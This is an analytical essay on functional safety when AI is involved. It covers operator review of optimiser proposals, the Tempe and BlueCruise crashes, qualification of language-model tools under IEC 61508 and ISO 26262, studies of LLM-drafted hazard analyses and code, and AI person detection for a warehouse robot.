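Owners who claim more than the typical risk reduction from an operator take on extra duties. Under HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and an operator who together reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 count as a low-integrity function. If the owner claims a factor above 10, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses count as a safety instrumented system, and the owner has to manage them as one.

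Even the typical figure has conditions. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, lists them for chemical plants:

- The alarm and the operator must be independent of the cause of the problem and of the other protection.
- The operator needs an unambiguous signal, written instructions for responding to it, and feedback that the response is working.
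- The operator must be able to finish in time, normally within half the time the process takes to become dangerous.
- The owner has to show that operators succeed at least nine times out of ten, preferably by drilling them.

Suppose the reactor's pressure takes 40 minutes to climb from the alarm to a dangerous level. The operator has half that time, 20 minutes, to respond. If it takes one minute to notice the alarm, ten to diagnose the cause and four to act, the operator finishes in time. If the pressure climbs in 20 minutes, the operator has only ten, and the owner can claim no credit for the response. Bridges also allows no credit if the operator would have to diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before.

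Under the independence condition, Bridges does not credit an operator with correcting a situation that the same operator caused, because the tiredness or distraction behind the first mistake may still be there. If an operator approves a dangerous target, the owner therefore can't also count on that operator to respond to the resulting alarm.

Some specialists doubt that plants meet these conditions. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to make sure that the response has a 90% chance of success. The response may fail before the operator can act, because the instrument is faulty or someone has disabled or suppressed the alarm.

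### The reactor with 1,000 proposals a year

Suppose the optimiser proposes 1,000 new targets a year, and seven unsafe ones pass the limiter. Assume each unsafe target the operator accepts leads to a demand on the pressure trip. Other causes add 0.1 demands a year. If technicians test the trip twice a year, it can handle 0.227 demands a year.

| Unsafe proposals the operator catches | Unsafe proposals accepted per year | Total demands per year | Can the trip handle them? |
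|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.6 | No |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.8 | No |
| 98.2% | 0.127 | 0.227 | Just |
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.17 | Yes |

An operator who reviews proposals as reliably as operators typically respond to alarms lets 0.7 unsafe proposals through each year. This would explain a rise in demands on the trip from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, a rate at which the trip needs SIL 3. An operator who catches only half of the unsafe proposals lets 3.5 through each year. The trip then faces more than one demand a year, so it no longer operates in low-demand mode.

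The owner can keep the existing trip only if the operator catches at least 98.2% of the unsafe proposals, which reduces their number by a factor of 55. HSE's best figure would meet this requirement, but HSE allows it only with exceptional care. HSE's limit of 10 applies to alarms, but an owner who claimed a factor of 55 for approvals would have little reason to treat the approval screen and its sensors less strictly than an alarm system.

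### Why reviewing is harder than responding

An alarm alerts the operator that something may be wrong, but an unsafe proposal appears on the same screen as the safe ones and looks much like them. In the example, one proposal in 143 is unsafe. If four operators share the work equally, each receives fewer than two unsafe proposals a year.

Researchers have studied automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than one should, for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarises their findings. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in a simulation of industrial monitoring in 1993, and Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic control in 2001. Others found it in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less complacent in simple tasks, but they detect failures less well when failures are rare.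 The NTSB concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

Improving the optimiser can therefore increase the number of unsafe proposals the operator accepts. Suppose retraining halves the number of unsafe proposals, from 7 to 3.5 a year, and the operator's catch rate falls from 90% to 75% because so few proposals are wrong. The operator now accepts 0.875 unsafe proposals a year instead of 0.7. The two catch rates are invented, but a real catch rate could also fall, so an owner should measure it again after improving the model.

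The NTSB's conclusion is consistent with the 90% credit for alarms because the tasks differ. The credit applies when the operator gets a clear signal and has practised the response. A reviewer gets no such signal and may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, a task for which Bridges would give no credit. Assuming 90% for a reviewer without further help is therefore optimistic.

### The Tempe crash

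On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with several lanes, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system. A woman in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over if necessary. The vehicle had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and approached at 45 mph (72 km/h). NTSB reconstructed the final seconds:

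| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The SUV leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 seconds | Last moment at which full braking would stop the SUV in time |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes |
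| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The SUV hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system tracked the pedestrian the whole time but never classified her as one, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the SUV's path. Its developers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

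Uber had designed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, both to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the strongest braking the system allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the developers had designed it not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. The pedestrian's survival therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

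The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass through the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

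The NTSB also criticised Uber for weakening the protection around her. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. When the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test vehicles. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

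A company that relies on a human supervisor should therefore investigate how that person is likely to fail as thoroughly as it would for a sensor. Uber had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own system's response to emergencies.

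### Supervised driving since Tempe

Millions of car owners who are not professional test drivers now do a job similar to the Tempe operator's. Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car on a motorway at night and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and killed both their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

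The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction caused by overreliance on the system. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about complacency, because a drunk, speeding driver can hit a stationary car without any automation.

Ford's cars use a camera to monitor the driver and give a warning if the driver looks away for too long. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer, so the San Antonio driver could look away repeatedly. The system also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road. The NTSB has recommended better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards.

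Bruce Hunter raised this problem on the System Safety mailing list in October 2025. He understood that Tesla's cars monitor the driver's eyes and stop driving themselves if the driver looks away, and he hoped that engineers treated this monitoring as a safety function too. The Ford crashes support his point. If the driver is the protection against the automation's errors, the camera that keeps the driver attentive is part of that protection, and someone should specify how dependable it must be.

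In the same thread, Chambers doubted drivers as supervisors because road authority engineers had taught him that motorway driving lulls people into assuming the traffic ahead will keep moving. Both Fords hit stationary vehicles. But this effect also slows the reactions of drivers who steer for themselves, so it doesn't show how much partial automation adds to the danger.

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare that impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, an update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to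 a more detailed engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using FSD. The number of reports had risen from 58 to 62 by December (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers who had accidents said that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says in its defence that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That instruction makes the driver responsible, but a process engineer would give little credit for it, because the driver gets no clear signal and little time to respond.

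These investigations do not show whether supervised cars crash more often than others, since comparing crash rates requires knowing the distance driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more filings on fatal crashes, but federal redactions limit what the public can learn from them, and a system can be active in a crash without causing it. Tesla claims that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June letter to the regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the company's statistics misleading and incomplete. Neither Tesla's claim nor the crash reports are a sound basis for quantifying how much protection the driver gives.

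### When people catch the error

Moments before the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and avoided the stationary car. In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford also swerved around the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit a barrier. Drivers who were watching the road could therefore see both hazards.

The best evidence that human supervisors provide protection comes from nuclear power stations. Bridges reports that control room operators who demonstrate their skills every year respond correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. He also cites estimates from 1983 that operators have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within ten minutes and a 99% chance within 40. The figures are old and partly inferred, but they suggest that people can be dependable if they have time, clear alarms and regular practice.

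This practice takes many hours but is feasible. One nuclear plant gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, including 60 hours spent demonstrating responses to critical alarms. For a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 critical responses, Bridges calculates that testing every operator on every response takes about 430 hours a year, or 22 hours per operator.

An operator can also do things that a simple trip cannot, such as recognising a false alarm and avoiding an unnecessary shutdown. Bridges gives this as a reason to use human responses at all. A reactor operator may notice that a proposed target makes no sense because a delivery of raw material was contaminated, even if no sensor measures the contamination.

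### When intervention makes things worse

A supervisor can also overrule an AI that is right. In ISO/IEC's example, a driver takes over from a car that is rightly being cautious on black ice. Suppose, similarly, that 20 of the optimiser's safe proposals each year are temperature reductions that the reactor needs because its cooling is getting worse. If an operator who has become suspicious of the optimiser refuses one in ten of them, the reactor stays too hot twice a year.

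If each refusal led to a demand on the trip, these two mistakes would matter more than the 0.7 unsafe proposals that a reviewer with a 90% catch rate accepts. An owner who records only how many bad proposals operators stop would not notice these mistakes, and might praise the suspicious operator. Owners should count both the unsafe proposals that operators accept and the safe ones they refuse.

### Designs that make review more dependable

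Operators can form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer. The reactor's operator would read the pressure, temperature and cooling flow, and enter a range of acceptable targets. The screen would show the AI's proposal only after that, with a warning if it lies outside the range. The warning gives the operator the clear signal otherwise missing. At five minutes per proposal, this takes about 83 hours a year. The method won't help if operators save time by entering the same wide range every day, so the owner should check the ranges as well as the decisions.

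Engineers can also insert test cases, which are deliberately unsafe proposals that the control system will never carry out. Operators don't know which proposals are tests. If they catch 30 out of 30, the owner can be about 95% confident that they miss no more than one in ten unsafe proposals. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least the 98.2% that the reactor needs, they would have to catch about 165 without a miss.

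With 165 tests a year, about one proposal in seven would be unsafe instead of one in 143. Operators would probably pay more attention, which is a benefit, but the owner could not assume they would stay as attentive after the tests ended. The tests must also resemble the optimiser's real mistakes, because operators who reject a target of 250 °C might still miss a target of 172 °C based on a faulty flow reading.

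Bridges's method for estimating human error shows roughly how much practice helps. It starts with an error probability of 0.0008 for a task practised several times a day. For someone who practises *n* times a year, the probability rises by a factor of about (250 ÷ *n*)^0.6. Bridges then multiplies by 3 for procedures of ordinary industrial quality and by 2 for slight fatigue. The result is 0.13 with one practice a year, which is too high for any credit, and 0.03 with monthly practice.

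Bridges multiplies the probability of failure by a further 5 for boring tasks that demand full attention for more than 45 minutes. A person who continuously supervises an optimiser would then fail with a probability of 0.15, even with monthly practice. The formula is a consultant's estimate for alarm responses, so the comparison between approval and supervision is more useful than the exact values. The comparison favours approval where there is time for it, because approval divides the work into short tasks.

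A second operator may help too. If two operators each catch 90% of unsafe proposals and make their mistakes independently, together they miss only 1%, or 0.07 a year. But if 5% of the unsafe proposals would deceive anyone who looks at the screen, at least 0.35 a year get past both operators, which is too many for the trip. The second operator therefore needs different information and should decide without knowing the first one's answer.

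The "what if" simulator from the approval procedure is most useful when the danger doesn't show in current readings. Operators can become complacent about the simulator too, so the owner should include some wrong forecasts among the test cases.

The owner can also reduce what the operator has to catch. Suppose a stricter limiter blocks six of the seven unsafe proposals. The operator then has to catch only about 87% of the rest to keep demands within the trip's limit. That is less than the typical credit for responding to an alarm. But the remaining proposals will be harder to recognise, because they pass every rule the engineers thought of and operators will see only about one a year. The owner would still need test cases to show that operators catch 87% of such proposals.

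## AI used to write and check safety-related software and analyses

If engineers ask a language model to write the program for the reactor's pressure trip, the model might add a routine that replaces any implausible sensor reading with the last plausible one. That routine might be sensible in an office program, but in the trip it is a mistake that can cause a systematic failure. If the sensor's cable breaks, the trip will keep comparing an old, normal pressure with its limit while the real pressure climbs.

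A missed hazard is harder to notice. If the reactor's stirrer stops, unreacted feed can collect and then react all at once when the stirrer restarts. If a model leaves this case out of the hazard analysis it drafts and nobody adds it, the engineers will write no requirement for it, the programmers no code and the testers no test. The reactor will then be unprotected against this hazard even if they all do their own work correctly.

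### How the standards grade tools

IEC 61508 uses the term "offline support tool" for software that helps engineers during development and does not run in the finished system. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk for the certification company UL Solutions, explains the three classes in the 2010 edition:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code, even indirectly. Examples are text editors and requirements tools that generate no code.
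- T2 tools support testing or verification. A faulty static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, can leave a defect undiscovered but cannot put one into the program.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the executable code, as a compiler does.

Engineers have to justify their choice of tool in every class. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and they have to qualify each new version. T1 tools need no qualification, which EL-Sayed calls a deficiency because errors in some T1 tools can affect safety and the standard doesn't require anyone to analyse that risk.

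In the car standard, ISO 26262, a tool's grade depends partly on the checks around it. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes how engineers first ask whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how likely they are to prevent or detect the wrong output. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives level 2 and anything less gives level 3, both of which require qualification. Engineers can qualify the tool through its record of previous use, an evaluation of how its supplier developed it, validation tests, or proof that the supplier followed a safety standard.

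The third edition of IEC 61508 is moving in the same direction. In the draft that EL-Sayed presented in 2024, a code generator for a SIL 2 function needs no minimum grade of confidence if engineers detect its errors directly in its output. It needs grade 1 if they detect errors only in something derived from the output, such as the compiled program, and grade 2 if they do neither. At SIL 4 the corresponding grades are 1, 3 and 4. Grade 1 mainly calls for a usage plan and user documentation. Grade 4 also calls for evidence of how the supplier designed and tested the tool's modules, and the vendor of a large language model could hardly provide that evidence.

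### A language model in three jobs

All three jobs in the table are at usage level B1 for the reactor's trip. The tool classes distinguish them, but not very helpfully.

| Job | Class in the 2010 edition | Effect of a mistake | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the hazard analysis | T1 on the usual reading | A hazard gets no protection | A separate analysis of the plant |
| Writing the trip's code | T3 | The trip acts wrongly or not at all | Code review, static analysis, tests against the requirements |
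| Generating tests | T2 | A defect stays in the code | Other tests, or defects that engineers plant on purpose |

An AI tool used for hazard analysis falls into the most lenient class, T1, although its mistakes are the hardest to find. An engineer could argue for T3 because a missing hazard changes the code indirectly, but the standard's examples of T1 tools make that argument difficult. The draft third edition exempts tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors. That exemption is reasonable for a text editor, but not for a model that proposes the hazards. The car standard's criterion suits hazard analysis better. Iskande lists misleading results in safety analyses among the risks of unqualified tools.

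If a coding agent generates tests and can also edit the program until they pass, it is writing code as well, and engineers should treat it as a T3 tool rather than a T2 tool.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A compiler translates a precisely defined language, and the same version normally turns the same source code into the same program. The compiler's supplier can test it against the language definition, and thousands of users report the faults they find. A language model has no comparable definition of correct output. The same request can produce different code each time, and the vendor may replace the model without renaming the service.

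All four ways to qualify a software tool are weaker when the tool is an AI model. Validation tests measure how often the model fails on a sample of requests, but engineers will word their next request differently. A record of previous use loses most of its value when the vendor changes the model. Evidence about how the model was developed has to come from the vendor. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) predicts that AI code generation will need the strictest category of qualification, and notes that the process is long and expensive while the models change rapidly.

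The results of an AI-assisted safety analysis can depend heavily on the model used. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for STPA, a method that examines how control actions could cause harm, for example because a controller gives them too late or not at all. When the researchers applied the tool to its own design, it recovered 26 of 29 safety principles with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only 15 with a weaker pair of models. An earlier result also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with deterministic settings. The tool therefore records the model version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of every request and answer.

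A company can remove some of the variation by running an open model on its own computers with a fixed version and settings, and can then decide when to change the model. But a fixed model can produce the same wrong code every time, so engineers still have to check the output. Instead of qualifying the tool, they can compare the outputs of different tools or test the output as part of normal development, according to a comment below Iskande's post. The comment adds that the third edition of IEC 61508 should make this option more explicit.

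*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that companies should qualify the whole workflow, because the same model can improve or worsen an analysis depending on how engineers use it. The paper notes that Annex C of the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 covers the qualification of AI tools, but criticises the annex for not explaining how AI output affects people's thinking.

### What review and testing can catch

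Companies usually allow AI-written work provided that a competent engineer reviews it and it then goes through normal verification. As an example of normal verification, CASS (2023), a British assessment scheme for IEC 61508, requires test cases for every software safety requirement and every mode of operation, including start-up, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. The people who validate the software must not have developed it. At SIL 2, a separate department reviews the validation plan.

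These tests are strong checks on code. Suppose a sensor fault is required to close the feed valve. When a tester unplugs the sensor, the valve stays open, which exposes the model's substitute reading. The test works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the program. But all these tests compare the software with its requirements, so they cannot reveal that the hazard analysis omitted the stirrer.

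Evidence on whether reviewers notice wrong statements more easily than missing ones is mixed and comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors and about the same share of planted omissions. In another study it cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The best language model configurations in the 2026 study found only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions, so using a second model as a checker is no easy remedy.

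Hazard analysts have no source document that lists every hazard, so their task is probably harder. Even if they noticed omissions as often as errors, an omission would be more dangerous. If a reviewer misses a wrong line of code, static analysis and testing can still catch it, but there may be no later check for a missing hazard.

### Experiments with hazard analyses

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what could cause deviations such as no flow or high pressure, and what would follow. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave one plant diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and models from the Llama and Gemini families. They compared the results with an expert's worksheet. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their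 scenarios were valid.

Both results can be true because a wrong scenario may use nearly the same words as a right one. For example, "High pressure because the outlet valve sticks open" differs from a correct entry by one word. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures for people to follow, although an engineer should first consider removing the hazard through design. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the experiment used a single diagram, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would perform on other plants.

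*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. It collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all about a car that produces drive force unintentionally, and tested the models on 1,000 of them. Each model had to describe the hazard, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how well people could control it. Those three ratings determine the ASIL, the car standard's equivalent of a SIL.

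GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives every ASIL grade equal weight. It chose the right grade in 41.5% of cases. Two engineers who separately reviewed the reference answers agreed about 90% of the time. A few fixed rules, such as rating any collision with a pedestrian as most severe, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The most worrying error was to grade a hazard QM, which means it needs no safety requirements under the standard, when experts had graded it ASIL A, B or C. Across the nine models, this happened in 14.9% of such cases. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. A company that asks for written reasoning as a safeguard could therefore get worse grades.

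Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but classify risk badly. The descriptions also seem weaker than this conclusion suggests. The models named who was at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for getting the chain of events right was 0.20 out of 1. The models often left out details that affect how well a driver can react, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead.

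How well language models perform STPA depends heavily on how much people help. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to treat the system as a connected whole or to build on their own earlier answers. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy, but its models completed individual tasks inside a tool for engineers.

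*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes that a model use design documents to draft the list at the center of a hardware failure analysis, which covers how each component can fail and whether diagnostics would detect it. A database that links each requirement to its evidence would restrict what the model can invent. The paper calls the risk of invented content unacceptable without such a restriction. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

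### Finding more hazards without narrowing the search

A draft with many wrong entries can still be useful if it contains one real hazard that the team would have missed. Siddique cites a study in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information. Lee and colleagues' cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent, but the engineers' time costs much more. Judging 34 scenarios at ten minutes each would take them nearly six hours.

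Whether engineers start from an AI draft may matter more than the quality of the draft. Siddique argues that engineers who do so adopt its categories, spend most of their effort checking what it contains, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. He estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but he did not measure this. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

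Suppose the reactor's engineers would find 80% of the hazards alone and the model finds 50%, independently of them. If the engineers work without seeing the model's draft and the two lists are then combined, the result covers 90% of the hazards, because both miss only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Suppose instead that the engineers read the draft first, and this halves their chance of finding a hazard outside it, from 80% to 40%. The total is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%, which is less than they would have found without the model. Reading the draft first leaves them worse off than working alone whenever it reduces that chance below 60%.

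These percentages are invented, and nobody can count the hazards that everyone missed. But they support a simple precaution, which is to finish the team's own analysis before anyone opens the model's. The engineers can then ask the model for gaps in their list and judge each suggestion. This helps only if the model and the team miss different hazards. A model that draws on incident reports may miss the same potentially catastrophic hazards as the team. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) warns that voluntary reports contain too few catastrophes, because people mostly report events they noticed and survived.

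*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a stricter division of work, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tried on a manufacturing cell that people share with robots. Engineers approve a description of the system before the language model may suggest hazards. The suggestions were better than an ordinary language model's, and the method took experts less time than a traditional workshop. It was still less complete than the experts' own analysis, so shortening the workshop to save time could lead to missed hazards.

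### Experiments with code and tests

Safety-related C and C++ programs usually have to follow coding rules such as MISRA, which restrict risky language features. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had models write 822 functions from the car software of the supplier AUMOVIO and counted violations of rules similar to the industry's. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

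| Who wrote the code | C: coding | C: architecture | C++: coding | C++: architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, also trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

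In C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code AUMOVIO had already shipped. The researchers, most of whom worked at Amazon, warn against taking this at face value. Models tend to test every input for errors, which the checker rewards. An engineer may leave out a test that another part of the program has already made, but the checker counts this as a violation because it only searches for patterns in the text of a single function. The extra tests can cause trouble, since they take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long the program will take to run.

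The experiment did not measure whether the code compiled, passed its tests or met its requirements, so it can't show whose code was safer. Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant for two weeks, and only one reported that its output always conformed to the rules. Several used the assistant to check code they had written themselves, which requires little trust in the code it writes.

Checks that don't depend on the model's own judgement seem to help. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite work from 2024 on programs for industrial controllers, the kind of computer that might trip the reactor. Extra training and repeated automatic verification raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%, but more than a quarter still failed. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) have a model draft Java code that formal verification then checks. This saves effort because the developer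 never has to read the formal models, but somebody should still confirm that the verified property is the one the plant needs.

Using AI to generate tests is reasonable in principle, because an additional test cannot make the finished trip function less safe unless it replaces a better test. A model can quickly propose tests with pressures just above and below the limit, a frozen reading, and two simultaneous faults. The engineer has to take the expected result from the requirement. If the model takes it from the code, a program that wrongly substitutes old readings will pass because the test expects them. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can miss the same defect, so the code and its tests should come from different sources. To check the tests, engineers can also plant 50 known defects in a copy of the program and count how many the tests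 reveal.

### Judging code by its properties

Some engineers would rather judge a program by its qualities than by whether a person or an AI wrote it. They can use the 16 desirable properties of safety software in IEC 61508-3, and Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists them. The table groups these properties roughly by where an assessor would look for evidence.

| Main evidence | Properties |
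|---|---|
| Requirements | Completeness; freedom from ambiguity |
| Code, analysis and tests | Correctness; freedom from faults; simplicity and understandability; freedom from interference; suitability for verification and validation; predictability; fault tolerance; freedom from common cause faults; timeliness |
| Development records | Repeatability; defined configuration; traceable closure of issues; ability to be safely modified; ability to be assessed as compliant |

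This view suits AI-written code, because the trip's program may be only 60 lines of ordinary C that engineers can inspect in full. If the program is simple, correct and fast enough, it isn't dangerous just because a language model wrote it. Human programmers also make mistakes, and the standard has never required an explanation of how their brains produce code.

Functional safety engineers object to AI-written code because IEC 61508 covers the development process as well as the finished code. Analog Devices explains that the code's properties should emerge from a rigorous lifecycle, to which more than 200 requirements contribute. Engineers have decades of experience with the mistakes people make when following that lifecycle, and far less with the mistakes language models make. AI-written code can also look tidy enough to make a reviewer less suspicious, and the AUMOVIO results show how easily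 it can score well on a superficial measure.

Engineers can answer much of this objection if they keep their existing process and use AI only to write the first draft. They still write the requirements, choose the design, record the model version and decide how to close each issue. They also reject any line that nobody on the team can explain. In the trip's program, they would reject the routine that substitutes old sensor readings before anyone ran it, because nobody could trace it to a requirement.

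## What is demanded when AI performs the safety function itself

If the warehouse owner wants to remove the laser scanner and let the camera stop the robot, the developers have to show that the trained model is dependable enough. According to safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless trains, standards contain no generally accepted procedure for AI that has to fulfil a SIL. A function has to meet the same safety requirements whether or not it uses AI. Machine learning developers supply metrics and thresholds, so somebody has to explain how these show that the function meets those requirements.

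According to ISO/IEC, developers can analyse the finished model until people understand its behaviour, which in theory would make it class I. They can also judge the model indirectly, from how they chose the data, trained it and tested it. Only the indirect approach is realistic for a camera model today. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper on industrial sites, divides the work into safety requirements, data collection, choice of algorithm, performance evaluation and measures against the remaining errors.

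### A slower robot and a smaller claim

At SIL 2, the model would be allowed to miss at most one person in ten million, so the developers would do better to aim for a lower SIL first. If the owner limits the robot to 0.3 m/s and pads its edges, a collision would usually cause bruises at worst, and the risk assessment would then assign SIL 1 to the stopping function. The speed limit needs its own safety-rated control, because the lower SIL depends on that limit.

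SIL 1 allows ten dangerous failures per million hours. The developers reserve four of these for the camera hardware, computer and brakes, which leaves six for the model. At ten encounters an hour, the model must miss no more than six people in ten million.

### Operating conditions and hazards

ISO/IEC expects developers to define as precisely as possible where and how the system will operate. The robot's developers might restrict it to one building with a dry, level floor, at least 150 lux of light, and no children. They also need to enforce each restriction. A light sensor can stop the robot when a lamp fails, and locked doors can keep children out. Requiring everyone to wear a reflective vest would be a poor restriction, because a visitor without a vest needs protection too.

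exida (2025) lists two things to confirm: the training data cover the whole operating domain, and people use the model only in scenarios that match those data. The hazard and risk analysis shows which scenarios matter most. The developers turn each hazardous situation into a requirement for the data:

| Hazardous situation | What the images must vary |
|---|---|
| Someone crouches at a low shelf | Posture, clothing, viewing angle, distance |
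| Someone steps out from behind a rack | Visible part of the body, direction, walking speed |
| Someone carries a large box | Size and colour of the box, visible part of the body |
| Someone lies on the floor after a fall | Position, direction, contrast with the floor |
| Someone stands on a ladder | Height, type of ladder, visible part of the legs |

### Four questions about the test data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 contains four criteria, which developers can treat as questions:

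- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are there enough data for each situation, and are they diverse enough?
- Do the results stay the same when an input changes in ways that people consider irrelevant?

To check that the images cover every scenario, the developers label each image with its attributes, then search the labels for each situation listed in the hazard analysis. If there are no images of people lying on the floor, the search will show this within seconds, but it can't find a situation that the hazard analysis omitted. This is partly why ISO/IEC values real-world tests, which can uncover unknown hazards.

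Covering all reasonable variations takes more work. Suppose the developers distinguish five postures, six types of clothing, four lighting levels, four degrees of concealment, four distances and three viewing angles. That makes 5,760 combinations. ISO/IEC suggests combinatorial testing, in which testers include every pair of values at least once. This needs at least 30 combinations (five postures times six types of clothing). But if the model misses people only when they crouch in dark clothes in dim light, the 30 combinations will probably not show it, because they include at most a quarter of the 120 combinations of posture, clothing and lighting. Staging all 5,760 at two minutes each would take 192 hours, which is practical for a safety function.

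The developers also have to check the images for accidental bias, for example if most of the crouching people wear green jackets. ISO/IEC's remedies are to collect more images, generate some by simulation, or remove some existing ones to restore the balance.

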